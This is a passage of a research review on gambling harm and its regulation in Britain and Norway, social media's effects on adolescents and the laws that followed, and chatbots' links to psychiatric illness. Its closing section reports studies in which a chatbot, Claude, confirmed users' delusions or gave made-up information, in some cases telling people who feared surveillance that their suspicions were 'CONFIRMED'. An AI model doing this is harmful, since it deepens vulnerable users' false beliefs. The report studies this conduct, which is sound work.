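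Much of the gap comes from how the surveys reach people. Most respondents to the Commission's survey fill in the questionnaire alone, and people seem to admit less when an interviewer is in the room. The Commission cites research that supports this, and Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by parents whose children took their own lives after gambling, defends the higher figure on similar grounds in *New GSGB data*. Critics suspect that the Commission's figure is too high, because people who gamble are more likely to answer questions about gambling. The true figure may lie between the two. Even 1% of adults would be more than half a million people.

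### Where the money comes from

Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers*, used large population surveys from France, Québec and Germany to estimate what share of gambling spending comes from people with gambling problems. They counted everyone with a PGSI score of 3 or more, or a similar result on the psychiatric checklist in the German survey, so their group is wider than the Commission's. Respondents in France and Québec reported what they usually spent on each game, which the researchers scaled up to a year. Respondents in Germany estimated their total winnings or losses over the past 12 months.

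In *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022) did much the same with British members of a YouGov panel who bet on sport at least once a month. They asked about the three months before the first Covid lockdown and a three-month period later in 2020.

| | Gamblers in the analysis | Share with a PGSI score of 3 or more, or equivalent | Their share of spending |
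|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2013–14 | 8,794 | 4.8% | 40.2% |
| Québec, 2012 | 7,529 | 2.7% | 30.6% |
| Germany | 2,923 | 4.6% | 32.0% |
| British sports bettors, before lockdown | 3,865 | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| British sports bettors, autumn 2020 | 2,980 | 14.1% | 43.5% |

People remember their gambling badly, and a few big spenders can change a survey's result. In Québec, 38 respondents with the most severe problems accounted for about a fifth of all spending, averaging nearly $24,000 a year each. Germany's survey included people recruited at gambling venues and treatment centres, so it may not represent German gamblers in general. Wardle and colleagues probably measured stakes more than losses, and a few of their respondents reported spending very large sums, in some cases £100,000 or more on one activity in three months. That may be why the share rose from 28.5% to 43.5% in less than a year.

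Spending is consistently concentrated among people whom gambling has harmed, but the degree depends on the game. In Québec, people with a score of 3 or more produced 10.5% of lottery revenue but 76.3% of slot machine revenue. About a third of the British sports bettors who also used online casinos had such a score, and they accounted for around 90% of the group's online casino spending. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviewed the research since 2010 and found five publications on the question. All pointed to a high concentration of spending among people whom gambling had harmed.

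Operators' records do not rely on players' memories. The economists David Forrest and Ian McHale used records of some 140,000 British accounts in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. In an earlier analysis, which Wardle and colleagues cite, Forrest and others found that 5% of players generated 82% of online casino revenue (the money operators keep after paying winnings). Such records measure losses accurately but do not show which heavy losers could afford them.

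In a 2024 study for the US state of Connecticut, Gemini Research estimated that the 1.8% of adults with a gambling problem produced about half of all sports betting revenue. The estimate depends on what gamblers said they spent and, because so few adults have a gambling problem, on the answers of a small group.

### The seller's conflict of interest

If a perfect safeguard had reduced French problem gamblers' average spending to that of other gamblers, sellers would have lost more than a third of their revenue. The other 95.2% of gamblers accounted for 59.8% of spending, so the total would have been 59.8 ÷ 0.952, or about 63% of what it was. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that operators' financial incentives are unlikely to fit well with efforts to reduce problem gambling.

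British officials accept that the conflict exists. In *Financial risk assessments update*, Rhodes (2026) writes on behalf of the Gambling Commission that any revenue lost to its new financial checks will come mainly from high spenders in financial difficulty. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) describes the industry as particularly reliant on a small proportion of higher-spending customers. The committee recommends banning gambling advertising and acknowledges that this would shrink the industry. The Commission once asked companies what share of their revenue came from people with gambling problems, but it keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders have to rely on surveys.

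Operators have some reasons to protect these players. They risk fines and bad publicity if they don't, and a bankrupt customer stops paying. But those consequences are uncertain and come later, while the revenue is immediate. The government also has a milder conflict of interest, because it has taxed online casino revenue at 40% since April 2026.

### Watching accounts and stepping in

The Commission requires operators to watch every customer's account for signs of harm. Rhodes lists spending patterns, time spent gambling, the use of tools such as deposit limits, and changes in payment methods as signs. An operator that sees such signs must respond, for example by messaging or phoning the customer, or by limiting or closing the account. It must also stop sending bonus offers to customers who show strong signs of harm.

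The Department for Culture, Media and Sport concluded in its white paper that operators had too often stepped in late or not at all. In March 2023 the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million after the Gambling Commission found, among other failures, that a new customer had spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. Software can also misjudge a player's risk. Betfair's algorithm had rated Luke Ashton as low risk before he died by suicide in 2021. A coroner concluded in 2023 that gambling disorder had contributed to his death and that Betfair had missed chances to intervene.

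There is good evidence that contacting heavy gamblers directly can reduce their spending. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, with about 3,000 customers from the 0.5% who spent the most. Staff phoned one group to talk about how much they had spent, sent a second group the same information by letter, and did not contact a third. Over the next 12 weeks, the players' expected losses (their stakes multiplied by the company's margin) fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the uncontacted group. Most of the effect lasted for a year. The trial measured gambling with only one company, so some players may have spent more elsewhere. A private company would also have a stronger financial reason not to make such calls.

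### Self-exclusion

Players who know they have a problem can register with GAMSTOP, a free scheme that shuts them out of every licensed gambling site for six months, a year or five years. They cannot cancel the exclusion before the period ends. All licensed online operators have had to take part since March 2020.

In a 2021 evaluation for GAMSTOP, about four in five of the users surveyed said they had stopped gambling or cut down. The evaluation had no comparison group, and people who register have already decided to stop, so some would have cut down anyway. In a Swedish survey, Håkansson and Henzel (2020) found that 38% of people who had signed up to the national self-exclusion scheme had gambled during their exclusion, though only a small number of respondents had ever signed up.

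GAMSTOP cannot block unlicensed sites, and some of these attract customers by advertising that they are not part of it. Like a warning label, the scheme helps only people who recognise that they are in trouble. More than half of those who scored 8 or more in the Commission's survey had sought no support for their gambling.

### Stake limits on online slots

A stake limit protects players whether or not anyone has noticed their problem. Until 2025, British law limited stakes on machines in arcades and betting shops but not on online slots. The white paper proposed an online limit of between £2 and £15 a spin, with stricter rules for the youngest adults. The government chose £5 for players aged 25 and over, from April 2025, and £2 for those aged 18 to 24, from May.

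Stake limits slow losses but don't cap them. A spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, so a player could make up to 1,440 spins an hour and stake £7,200 at £5 a spin. If the game pays back 95% of stakes, the player would lose an average of £360 an hour, or £144 at £2 a spin. Either loss could ruin someone who plays every night, but before the limits a player staking £100 a spin at the same speed could have expected to lose £7,200 an hour.

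It is too early to know whether the limits have reduced harm. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino revenue still rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025/26, almost exactly the limits' first year. The rise could have come from new players who bet small amounts, so it does not prove that heavy players are losing as much as before. In the Commission's survey, the share of adults with a score of 8 or more has been stable for three years, but many people who answered in 2025 were describing months before the limits began.

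### Financial checks

British operators already make one kind of financial check and will soon have to make another. In the existing check, they look for public signs of money trouble, such as a bankruptcy or a court judgment for debt. The Gambling Commission introduced it in August 2024 for customers whose net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) passed £500 in 30 days, and lowered the threshold to £150 in February 2025.

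The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) announces the second check, for the biggest spenders. When a customer's deposits pass a threshold, the operator will ask a credit reference agency for an overall assessment of the customer's finances. The agency will also report any defaults, serious or multiple arrears, and debt management plans. The customer will not have to send documents, and the check will not affect their credit score.

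| | Aged 25 and over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | over £5,000 in 24 hours | over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The Commission tested the system in a pilot. High-spending customers were two to five times as likely as people in the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. The agencies could assess 97% of the accounts above the thresholds without asking for documents. Since fewer than 3% of accounts will need an assessment, fewer than one in 1,000 will need one that can't be done without documents. The pilot gave good evidence that the checks are practical, but it did not establish whether they reduce harm.

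The first stage will miss many people. A 40-year-old could deposit £2,000 a day for a month, £60,000 in all, without triggering an assessment. Even the final thresholds would not catch someone on a low wage who loses £900 a month. Rhodes replies that operators should see credit data only when spending is high, because the data are sensitive, and that operators must watch for other signs of harm in everyone. Players can also spread deposits across several companies. The white paper notes that people with gambling problems usually hold more than one account, and proposed that operators share data about customers who cause serious concern.

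The Commission has also said that, in the early stages, it will not punish an operator that fails to act on the result of an assessment, because it wants to give companies time to work out a proportionate response. Its other rules still apply, but for now an operator could learn that a customer is deep in debt and do very little about it, and it has a financial reason to do little. The checks have no start date yet. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the Commission said in mid-November that it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

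### The levy

Since April 2025 gambling companies have had to pay a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of their revenue, with online operators paying the highest rate. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

The levy replaced voluntary donations, which had let companies decide how much to give and to whom. Researchers and treatment clinics no longer depend on the gambling industry's goodwill. But the levy takes only about a penny from each pound of online revenue, too little to change operators' incentives, and it mostly funds help after the harm has begun.

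### Norway's binding loss limits

Norway limits losses directly. By the early 2000s, slot machines were common there in shops and kiosks as well as arcades. The government banned them from accepting banknotes in 2006 and removed them all in July 2007. Norsk Tipping, which has a monopoly on most forms of gambling, later installed new machines that work only with a personal card and stop when the player reaches a loss limit. In 2016 it capped each customer's losses across its games at 20,000 kroner (roughly £1,500) a month, with lower caps for the riskiest games. Players can also set themselves a lower limit.

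Ingeborg Lund (2009) followed people who had played the old machines and found that they gambled less often and had fewer problems after the removal. She found little sign that large numbers had moved to other games. University of Bergen surveys found that the share of Norwegians with a gambling problem fell from 1.4% in 2019 to 0.6% in 2022. The loss limits may have contributed, but the pandemic occurred between the two surveys, and Norway also tightened other rules. Norwegians can still reach foreign sites, where the limits do not apply.

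Limits that players choose themselves seem to do much less. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned 4,328 customers of a Nordic gambling site to receive either a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. The prompt led more people to set one, but it made no difference to how much they lost. Players could pick any amount, and someone who sets a limit of £5,000 may never reach it.

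### Intrusion, unlicensed sites and the case against limits

British gambling companies have fought the financial checks, as has the racing industry, which depends on betting for much of its income. Gaming Intelligence reported that the Betting and Gaming Council, the companies' trade body, and the British Horseracing Authority were both disappointed by the decision. In *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether the scheme is proportionate and describes the pilot as beset by unresolved issues.

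Many people feel that a bookmaker should not look into their debts, since a car dealer would not do so before a cash sale. Rhodes answers that the great majority will never face an assessment, and that many operators already ask big spenders for documents, which customers dislike more than assessments. This is a fair reply to people who would otherwise have to send in their bank statements, but not to those who object to any check.

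A more technical complaint is that credit agencies can give different results for the same person. Rhodes thinks this is most likely because one agency has missed some of the person's financial difficulties. If so, the system will overlook people in trouble more often than it wrongly flags people with healthy finances. Some false alarms are still unavoidable, because the system will also flag people whose debts have nothing to do with gambling.

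Operators also warn that restrictions will drive players to unlicensed sites, which have no safeguards. In a 2024 study for the Betting and Gaming Council, Frontier Economics estimated that 1.5 million people in Britain stake up to £4.3 billion a year on such sites. The industry paid for that estimate, and illegal markets are hard to measure, but the risk is real. It is probably greatest for the people the rules are meant to protect, since a player stopped in the middle of a losing streak has a strong urge to carry on elsewhere. Rhodes argues that fewer customers will leave if checks require no paperwork and operators respond proportionately. The government has also set up a taskforce on illegal gambling and is consulting on a ban on advertising and sponsorship deals with unlicensed operators, according to the House of Lords Library.

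In *The Crack Cocaine of Gambling?* (2013), Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, criticized the case for stake limits on betting-shop machines, which then accepted £100 a spin. He argued that problem gambling had not clearly increased as the machines spread, and that people with a gambling problem could switch to another game because they usually play several kinds. Limits also restrict players who have never been harmed, although some researchers claim that low-risk gamblers are so numerous that they bear most of the total harm.

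Snowdon's first argument is weaker than it looks, because surveys that give estimates as different as 1% and 2.7% for the share of adults with a gambling problem could easily miss a serious rise among the users of one machine. The second is plausible, but the Norwegian players mostly did not switch when their machines disappeared. Britain cut the maximum stake on betting-shop machines to £2 in April 2019, but the change applied to the whole country at once, so nobody can say with confidence how much harm it prevented.

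## What has been learned from regulating social media, where average effects are small?

Few people doubt that gambling ruins some players, but researchers still disagree about whether social media harms the average teenager at all. Several governments have restricted it anyway. Most of the new rules are based on age, which a law can define far more easily than vulnerability.

### A very small correlation

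For years, different teams drew opposite conclusions from the same large surveys of teenagers. Analysts must choose which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use and what else to adjust for, and each choice can change the answer. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) therefore ran thousands of defensible analyses and reported them all. They used three surveys from the United States and Britain, covering 355,358 adolescents, most of them aged 12 to 18. The British survey alone allowed about 600 million combinations of choices, so Orben and Przybylski ran about 20,000 of them. Orben describes the work in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis.

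In three surveys, teenagers who used more technology reported slightly lower well-being. The median associations were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative link with well-being than technology use did. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which Orben and Przybylski thought was probably too little to justify a change of policy.

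Even this small link may not be an effect of technology. In the British survey, it shrank from −0.068 to −0.005 after adjusting for family circumstances such as income and the mother's mental health. It disappeared when parents, not teenagers, rated the teenager's well-being. But the overall figures combine social media with television and computer games. Hours on social media alone explained about 0.9% of the variation in the British survey, and Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) found a much stronger link when they reanalysed the surveys looking only at girls and social media.

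A correlation this small is compatible with serious harm to a few users. Suppose that among a million adolescents, half are heavy users. Heavy use has no effect on 98% of these heavy users but lowers the well-being of the other 2% by three standard deviations, enough to take an average teenager into the lowest 0.2%. Heavy use would then seriously harm 10,000 teenagers, but it would lower the heavy users' average by only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 standard deviations and explain less than 0.1% of the variation in well-being.

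The same correlation would appear if heavy use made all 500,000 very slightly less happy, or if it had no effect and unhappy teenagers spent more time on their phones. So a small correlation can't rule out that the 10,000 exist, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Following individual teenagers

One way to separate these possibilities is to question the same people repeatedly. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), for their study *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, asked 63 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds how happy they felt, six times a day for a week. On average, having just scrolled through other people's posts made no difference to their happiness. But 46% tended to feel better after scrolling, and 10% tended to feel worse.

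Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), some of them from the same Amsterdam group, ran a much longer study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*. Every evening for 100 days, 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 reported how happy they had felt and how long they had spent on their three favourite platforms. This time most of them were less happy on days when they used the platforms more.

In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* (2025), Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski reanalysed the data from the 63 teenagers. Each teenager's week of answers was so noisy that the researchers could confidently call the effect more than negligible for only one of them. They also pointed out that the original method pulls each person's estimate towards the average, which hides real differences. When they instead estimated the spread in the wider population, the share who felt worse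 rose to 23%, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 39%.

| | Beyens and colleagues | Reanalysis by Vuorre and colleagues | Van der Wal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 63 | the same 63 | 479 |
| Felt worse | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| Little or no difference | 44% | 24% | 24% |
| Felt better | 46% | 53% | 11% |

The 10% and 64% figures are compatible because one study asked about mood within the hour and the other about the whole day, and the two used different cutoffs for a negative effect. Van der Wal and colleagues counted any effect below −0.05 as negative, and their average was −0.08, so the typical participant was counted as negatively affected. That average is equivalent to a drop of one or two points on a 100-point happiness scale on a day of much heavier use than usual. It is also unclear from the diaries whether the low mood or the heavier use came first, since a bad day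 may lead a teenager to use the phone more.

It is also unclear whether the same teenagers stay vulnerable. *Changing or stable?* compared adolescents' reactions to social media in two rounds of such questioning and found a correlation of only 0.11. Those who reacted worst in the first round were mostly not those who did so in the second. Some of this change is probably noise, but if the rest is real, susceptibility is largely temporary, and a regulator could not draw up a lasting list of vulnerable users.

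These studies are strong evidence that social media affects people differently. They provide little evidence about serious harm, because they measured everyday happiness in a few hundred volunteers.

### Experiments and compulsive use

Experiments are better evidence of cause. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants who cut down on social media, gave it up for a while or carried on as usual. Cutting back reduced depressive symptoms by a quarter of a standard deviation (margin of error 0.10 to 0.41), a good deal more than the survey correlations would suggest. But participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break to help may report that it did. The pooled figure is also an average, though results differed between trials by more than chance would explain.

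Hours of use may be the wrong thing to measure. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2025) followed 4,285 American children from about the age of ten. Nearly a third showed increasingly compulsive use of social media, such as finding it hard to stop or using it to forget their problems. These children were about twice as likely to report suicidal behaviour as those whose compulsive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study was not linked to suicidal behaviour. Compulsive use could be an early sign of distress rather than its cause. Sarma raises the same difficulty about heavy chatbot use.

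Teenagers who already have a mental health condition seem to use social media differently from those who don't. Fassi and colleagues (2025), summarised in the National Elf Service's *Young people with mental health conditions use social media differently*, analysed a British survey of 3,340 adolescents whose mental health had been assessed by clinical raters. Those with a condition spent about 50 minutes more a day on social media. Among those with anxiety or depression, 48% compared themselves with others online, against 24% of adolescents without a condition. *Connected but at Risk*, a 2025 review, concludes that harm is more likely when susceptible adolescents, including those who already have symptoms or tend to brood, experience particular triggers such as harassment or lost sleep.

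### What the companies knew

Social media companies can see what each user looks at and for how long, and can survey users about how they feel. In 2019, Justin Cheng and two colleagues at Facebook published a study that matched survey answers from 20,000 American users to Facebook's logs. At most 3.1% said they had trouble controlling their use and that it seriously affected their sleep, work or relationships. These users were more likely than others to be going through a major life event such as a breakup. Later internal surveys, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, found compulsive use in about one user in eight. The 2019 study and the later surveys defined problem use differently, and outsiders could not repeat them.

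The Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owned, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram. Facebook replied that the one in three referred only to girls who already had body image issues. It added that for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram made things better than worse. Both accounts may be accurate, and together they suggest that Instagram comforts many troubled users and hurts some. But both rely on teenagers' opinions about what caused their feelings, which are weak evidence.

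In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal study by Meta. The researchers identified 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Content close to the promotion of eating disorders made up 10.5% of what these teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers in the study. The researchers could not tell whether the posts made the teenagers feel worse or whether unhappy teenagers looked for such posts. Either way, an algorithm that shows people more of what they linger on may show the most harmful posts to the people least able to cope with them.

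Court filings that became public a month later described Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta had ended the project without publishing the results. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying evidence, while Meta said the method was flawed. Independent scientists could have assessed the method if they had access to the data, but no law then required Meta to share it.

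Families have also struggled to get data from platforms. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. An inquest examined the posts only after nearly five years and repeated requests to Meta. The coroner concluded in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way.

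### European and British duties to assess risk

Governments have since tried several remedies.

| | What companies must do | Whom the rule protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | All users, with extra duties to minors |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Assess risks to children and keep the most harmful content away from them | Mainly under-18s |
| Australia, minimum age | Take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts | Under-16s |
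| California, 2026 law | Remove features such as infinite scroll for under-16s, or exclude them | Under-16s |

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Every year, these platforms must look for systemic risks, including serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being. They must then reduce those risks, by changing their design if necessary, and pay for an independent audit. A company therefore can't comply simply by showing that its average user is fine. But the company writes the assessment itself, and "systemic" is vague enough that it can be disputed how many people must be harmed before a risk qualifies.

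In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised feed could lead to compulsive use, and suggested that TikTok change the basic design of its service. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision or imposes any fine.

Since October 2025, the Act has also let researchers vetted by a regulator demand internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. This access may prove more useful than any single ban, because it could let researchers match what users saw to what happened to them. So far, companies have resisted even the older duty to share public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

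Britain's Online Safety Act focuses on content and on children. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to prevent them from seeing material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services that allow such material must use effective age checks. Services must also assess any other content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". The Act gives no figure for an appreciable number, so it is unclear whether one child in 10,000 would count. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also now obtain a dead child's data for a coroner.

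The Act gives adults much less protection. Parliament dropped a proposed duty on content that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics objected that it would lead companies to remove lawful speech. The largest services must instead offer adults optional filters, which will mainly help those who know they need them.

### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The requirement applied to ten services, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and children and parents face no penalties. Most platforms already had a minimum age of 13 but enforced it so loosely that nearly two-thirds of 11- and 12-year-olds reported having accounts in 2025, according to Children and Screens' *Social Media Youth Mental Health Research at a Glance* (2026).

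*Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is the first official evaluation of the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the ban to 42.1% three months later. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reported that use with or without an account fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children often did not need to evade age checks to keep an account. Half of those who kept one said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

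In a study published in the *British Medical Journal*, University of Newcastle researchers questioned 408 adolescents before Australia's social media ban for under-16s and three months after it. They found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents used a fake account, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among those aged 12 and 13.

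Most children in the official survey reported little or no change in their well-being. This is poor evidence against age limits, since most of the children were still using social media. Even a well-enforced limit would be hard to judge after three months. The limit also covers the whole country at once, like Britain's stake limit on betting-shop machines, so there is no comparison group within the country.

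The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. If the limit caused this, it has made some children's use less visible to their parents, who are best placed to notice that something is wrong.

eSafety is investigating five platforms, which face fines of up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum. Courts were due to hear challenges to the rule in November, as EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported. Other governments did not wait for results. France, Spain and Greece had all announced plans for bans by February 2026, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), and Britain has since moved in the same direction.

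### California's law on addictive features

In 2024, California enacted a law requiring a parent's consent before minors can be shown "addictive" feeds, meaning posts selected using data about the user. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of it.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a stricter law, along with another that limits teenagers' conversations with chatbots. CalMatters reported that companies must either stop offering tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Removing the features would let a 15-year-old stay in touch with friends without some of the tools that make it hard to stop scrolling, but a company that finds this too expensive can exclude all under-16s, as Australia's ban requires.

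### The American trials

American courts had meanwhile begun to consider design too. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for injured users challenged design features instead, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

The first such case to reach a jury opened in Los Angeles early in 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she had become addicted and that the addiction had worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Meta's lawyers blamed her troubled home life.

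On 25 March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her injuries. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

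Meta and YouTube both appealed in July. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta is challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed within days of Meta.

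The jurors had to decide only whether Instagram had helped to injure this plaintiff, not whether it harms most teenagers. A small average effect is therefore a weaker defence in court than in a policy debate, though the law on unusually sensitive victims is complicated. For the same reason, the verdict is no evidence of how many others have suffered similar harm. The $6 million is trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and the total could become significant if many more plaintiffs win.

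A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. That case was mainly about sexual predators rather than compulsive use, and Meta said it would appeal.

### Age as a stand-in for vulnerability

Some evidence suggests that younger users are more vulnerable. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 just before Australia's age limit for social media began. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But age at first use explained only 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression, and children with difficulties at home may also start earlier.

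Orben and colleagues (2022) looked for ages at which heavier use predicted a fall in life satisfaction a year later. They found this at 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys and 19 for both. An age limit of 16 would cover the first two periods but not the one at 19.

Among teenagers, age seems to barely distinguish those harmed by social media from those who aren't. In the 100-day Dutch study, adolescents who experienced mostly negative effects had a mean age of 16.03, compared with 16.02 for those who experienced mostly positive effects. This suggests that the effects of social media don't change much when a teenager turns 16. However, the positive group had only about 24 people, and nobody in the study was under 14, so the finding can't be applied to ten-year-olds.

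Many of the people a limit restricts would not have been harmed. Among the 14- and 15-year-olds whom Beyens and colleagues followed, 10% felt worse after scrolling, and the figures of Vuorre and colleagues give 23%. These percentages would be the positive predictive value of an under-16 limit if it were a medical test for feeling worse after scrolling. The gene test for abacavir had a predictive value of 48%, and patients it wrongly excluded could take another drug. About half of the 14- and 15-year-olds felt better after scrolling and would lose something under a limit. The predictive value for serious harm must be far lower, because serious harm is much rarer than a dip in mood.

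An age limit still has advantages over a rule aimed only at troubled teenagers. Nobody has to disclose a diagnosis or recognise that they are ill. Because it covers everyone of the same age, it may also weaken the pressure to join social media. A rule for troubled teenagers alone could not do that, and might increase the pressure by cutting them off from their friends. Three months after Australia's limit began, the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out had fallen from 43.3% to 36.3%, even though most had not stopped using it.

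An age limit does not protect vulnerable users above it, such as a depressed 17-year-old or an adult who can't stop scrolling. California's law has the same gap, because a company that removes infinite scroll for a 15-year-old may restore it when the user turns 16. The design changes that the European Commission wants TikTok to make could apply to users of every age.

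## How often do chatbots seem to cause or worsen psychiatric illness?

Nobody yet knows how often chatbots cause or worsen psychiatric illness. Researchers who study social media can debate the results of large surveys and randomised trials. For chatbots, there are two companies' analyses of conversations with their own products, two searches of hospital records, a collection of voluntary reports and some surveys. Their figures range from about 10 recorded cases per million residents a year to 700 flagged users per million in a single week, mainly because they count different things.

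### Signs of illness in conversations

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one category.

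*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. If the old rates still held, the totals would be 630,000 and 1.35 million.

OpenAI did not estimate how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed. Its software looked for signs of illness, whatever the cause. It would count a man with long-standing bipolar disorder who described his manic plans to ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT gave him sensible advice. It would also miss a woman whose delusions had grown over months of conversation if she wrote nothing odd that week. It is also unclear how many of the 0.07% had full psychosis. Most of the cases reported so far involve delusions, more often grandiose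 than paranoid, without hallucinations or disordered thinking.

OpenAI warned that its software raises false alarms, because a detector sensitive enough to find most troubled users will also flag some healthy ones. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose one user in 10,000 is having an episode, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags six in every 10,000 of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 80 of the 100 who are ill and about 600 who are not. OpenAI would report a rate of about 0.07% when the true rate was 0.01%. The company's post gives no error rates, so the true share could be well below 0.07%, or above it if the software misses many cases.

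The software also had little evidence about each user it flagged. About 0.01% of all messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which works out to roughly a seventh of an average user's weekly messages for each flagged user. If the average user sends 21 messages a week, a flagged user sent about three that showed possible signs. A psychiatrist would want much more information before diagnosing psychosis.

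Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has instead measured how often conversations with it could distort a user's view of reality. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest. It found a severe potential for distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. In some of these, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

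Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, also appeared in 0.048% of all conversations (margin of error 0.045% to 0.052%). About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

Many of the distorted beliefs probably had nothing to do with psychosis. The most common subject of conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion was what another person was thinking or feeling. The check on the grading was also fairly loose. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and a conversation that the model rated "severe" and a human rated "moderate" would still pass.

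Sharma and colleagues think their figures for users who adopted a distorted belief are probably too low, since people who act on bad advice may never tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the model may also have wrongly classified some conversations as delusional.

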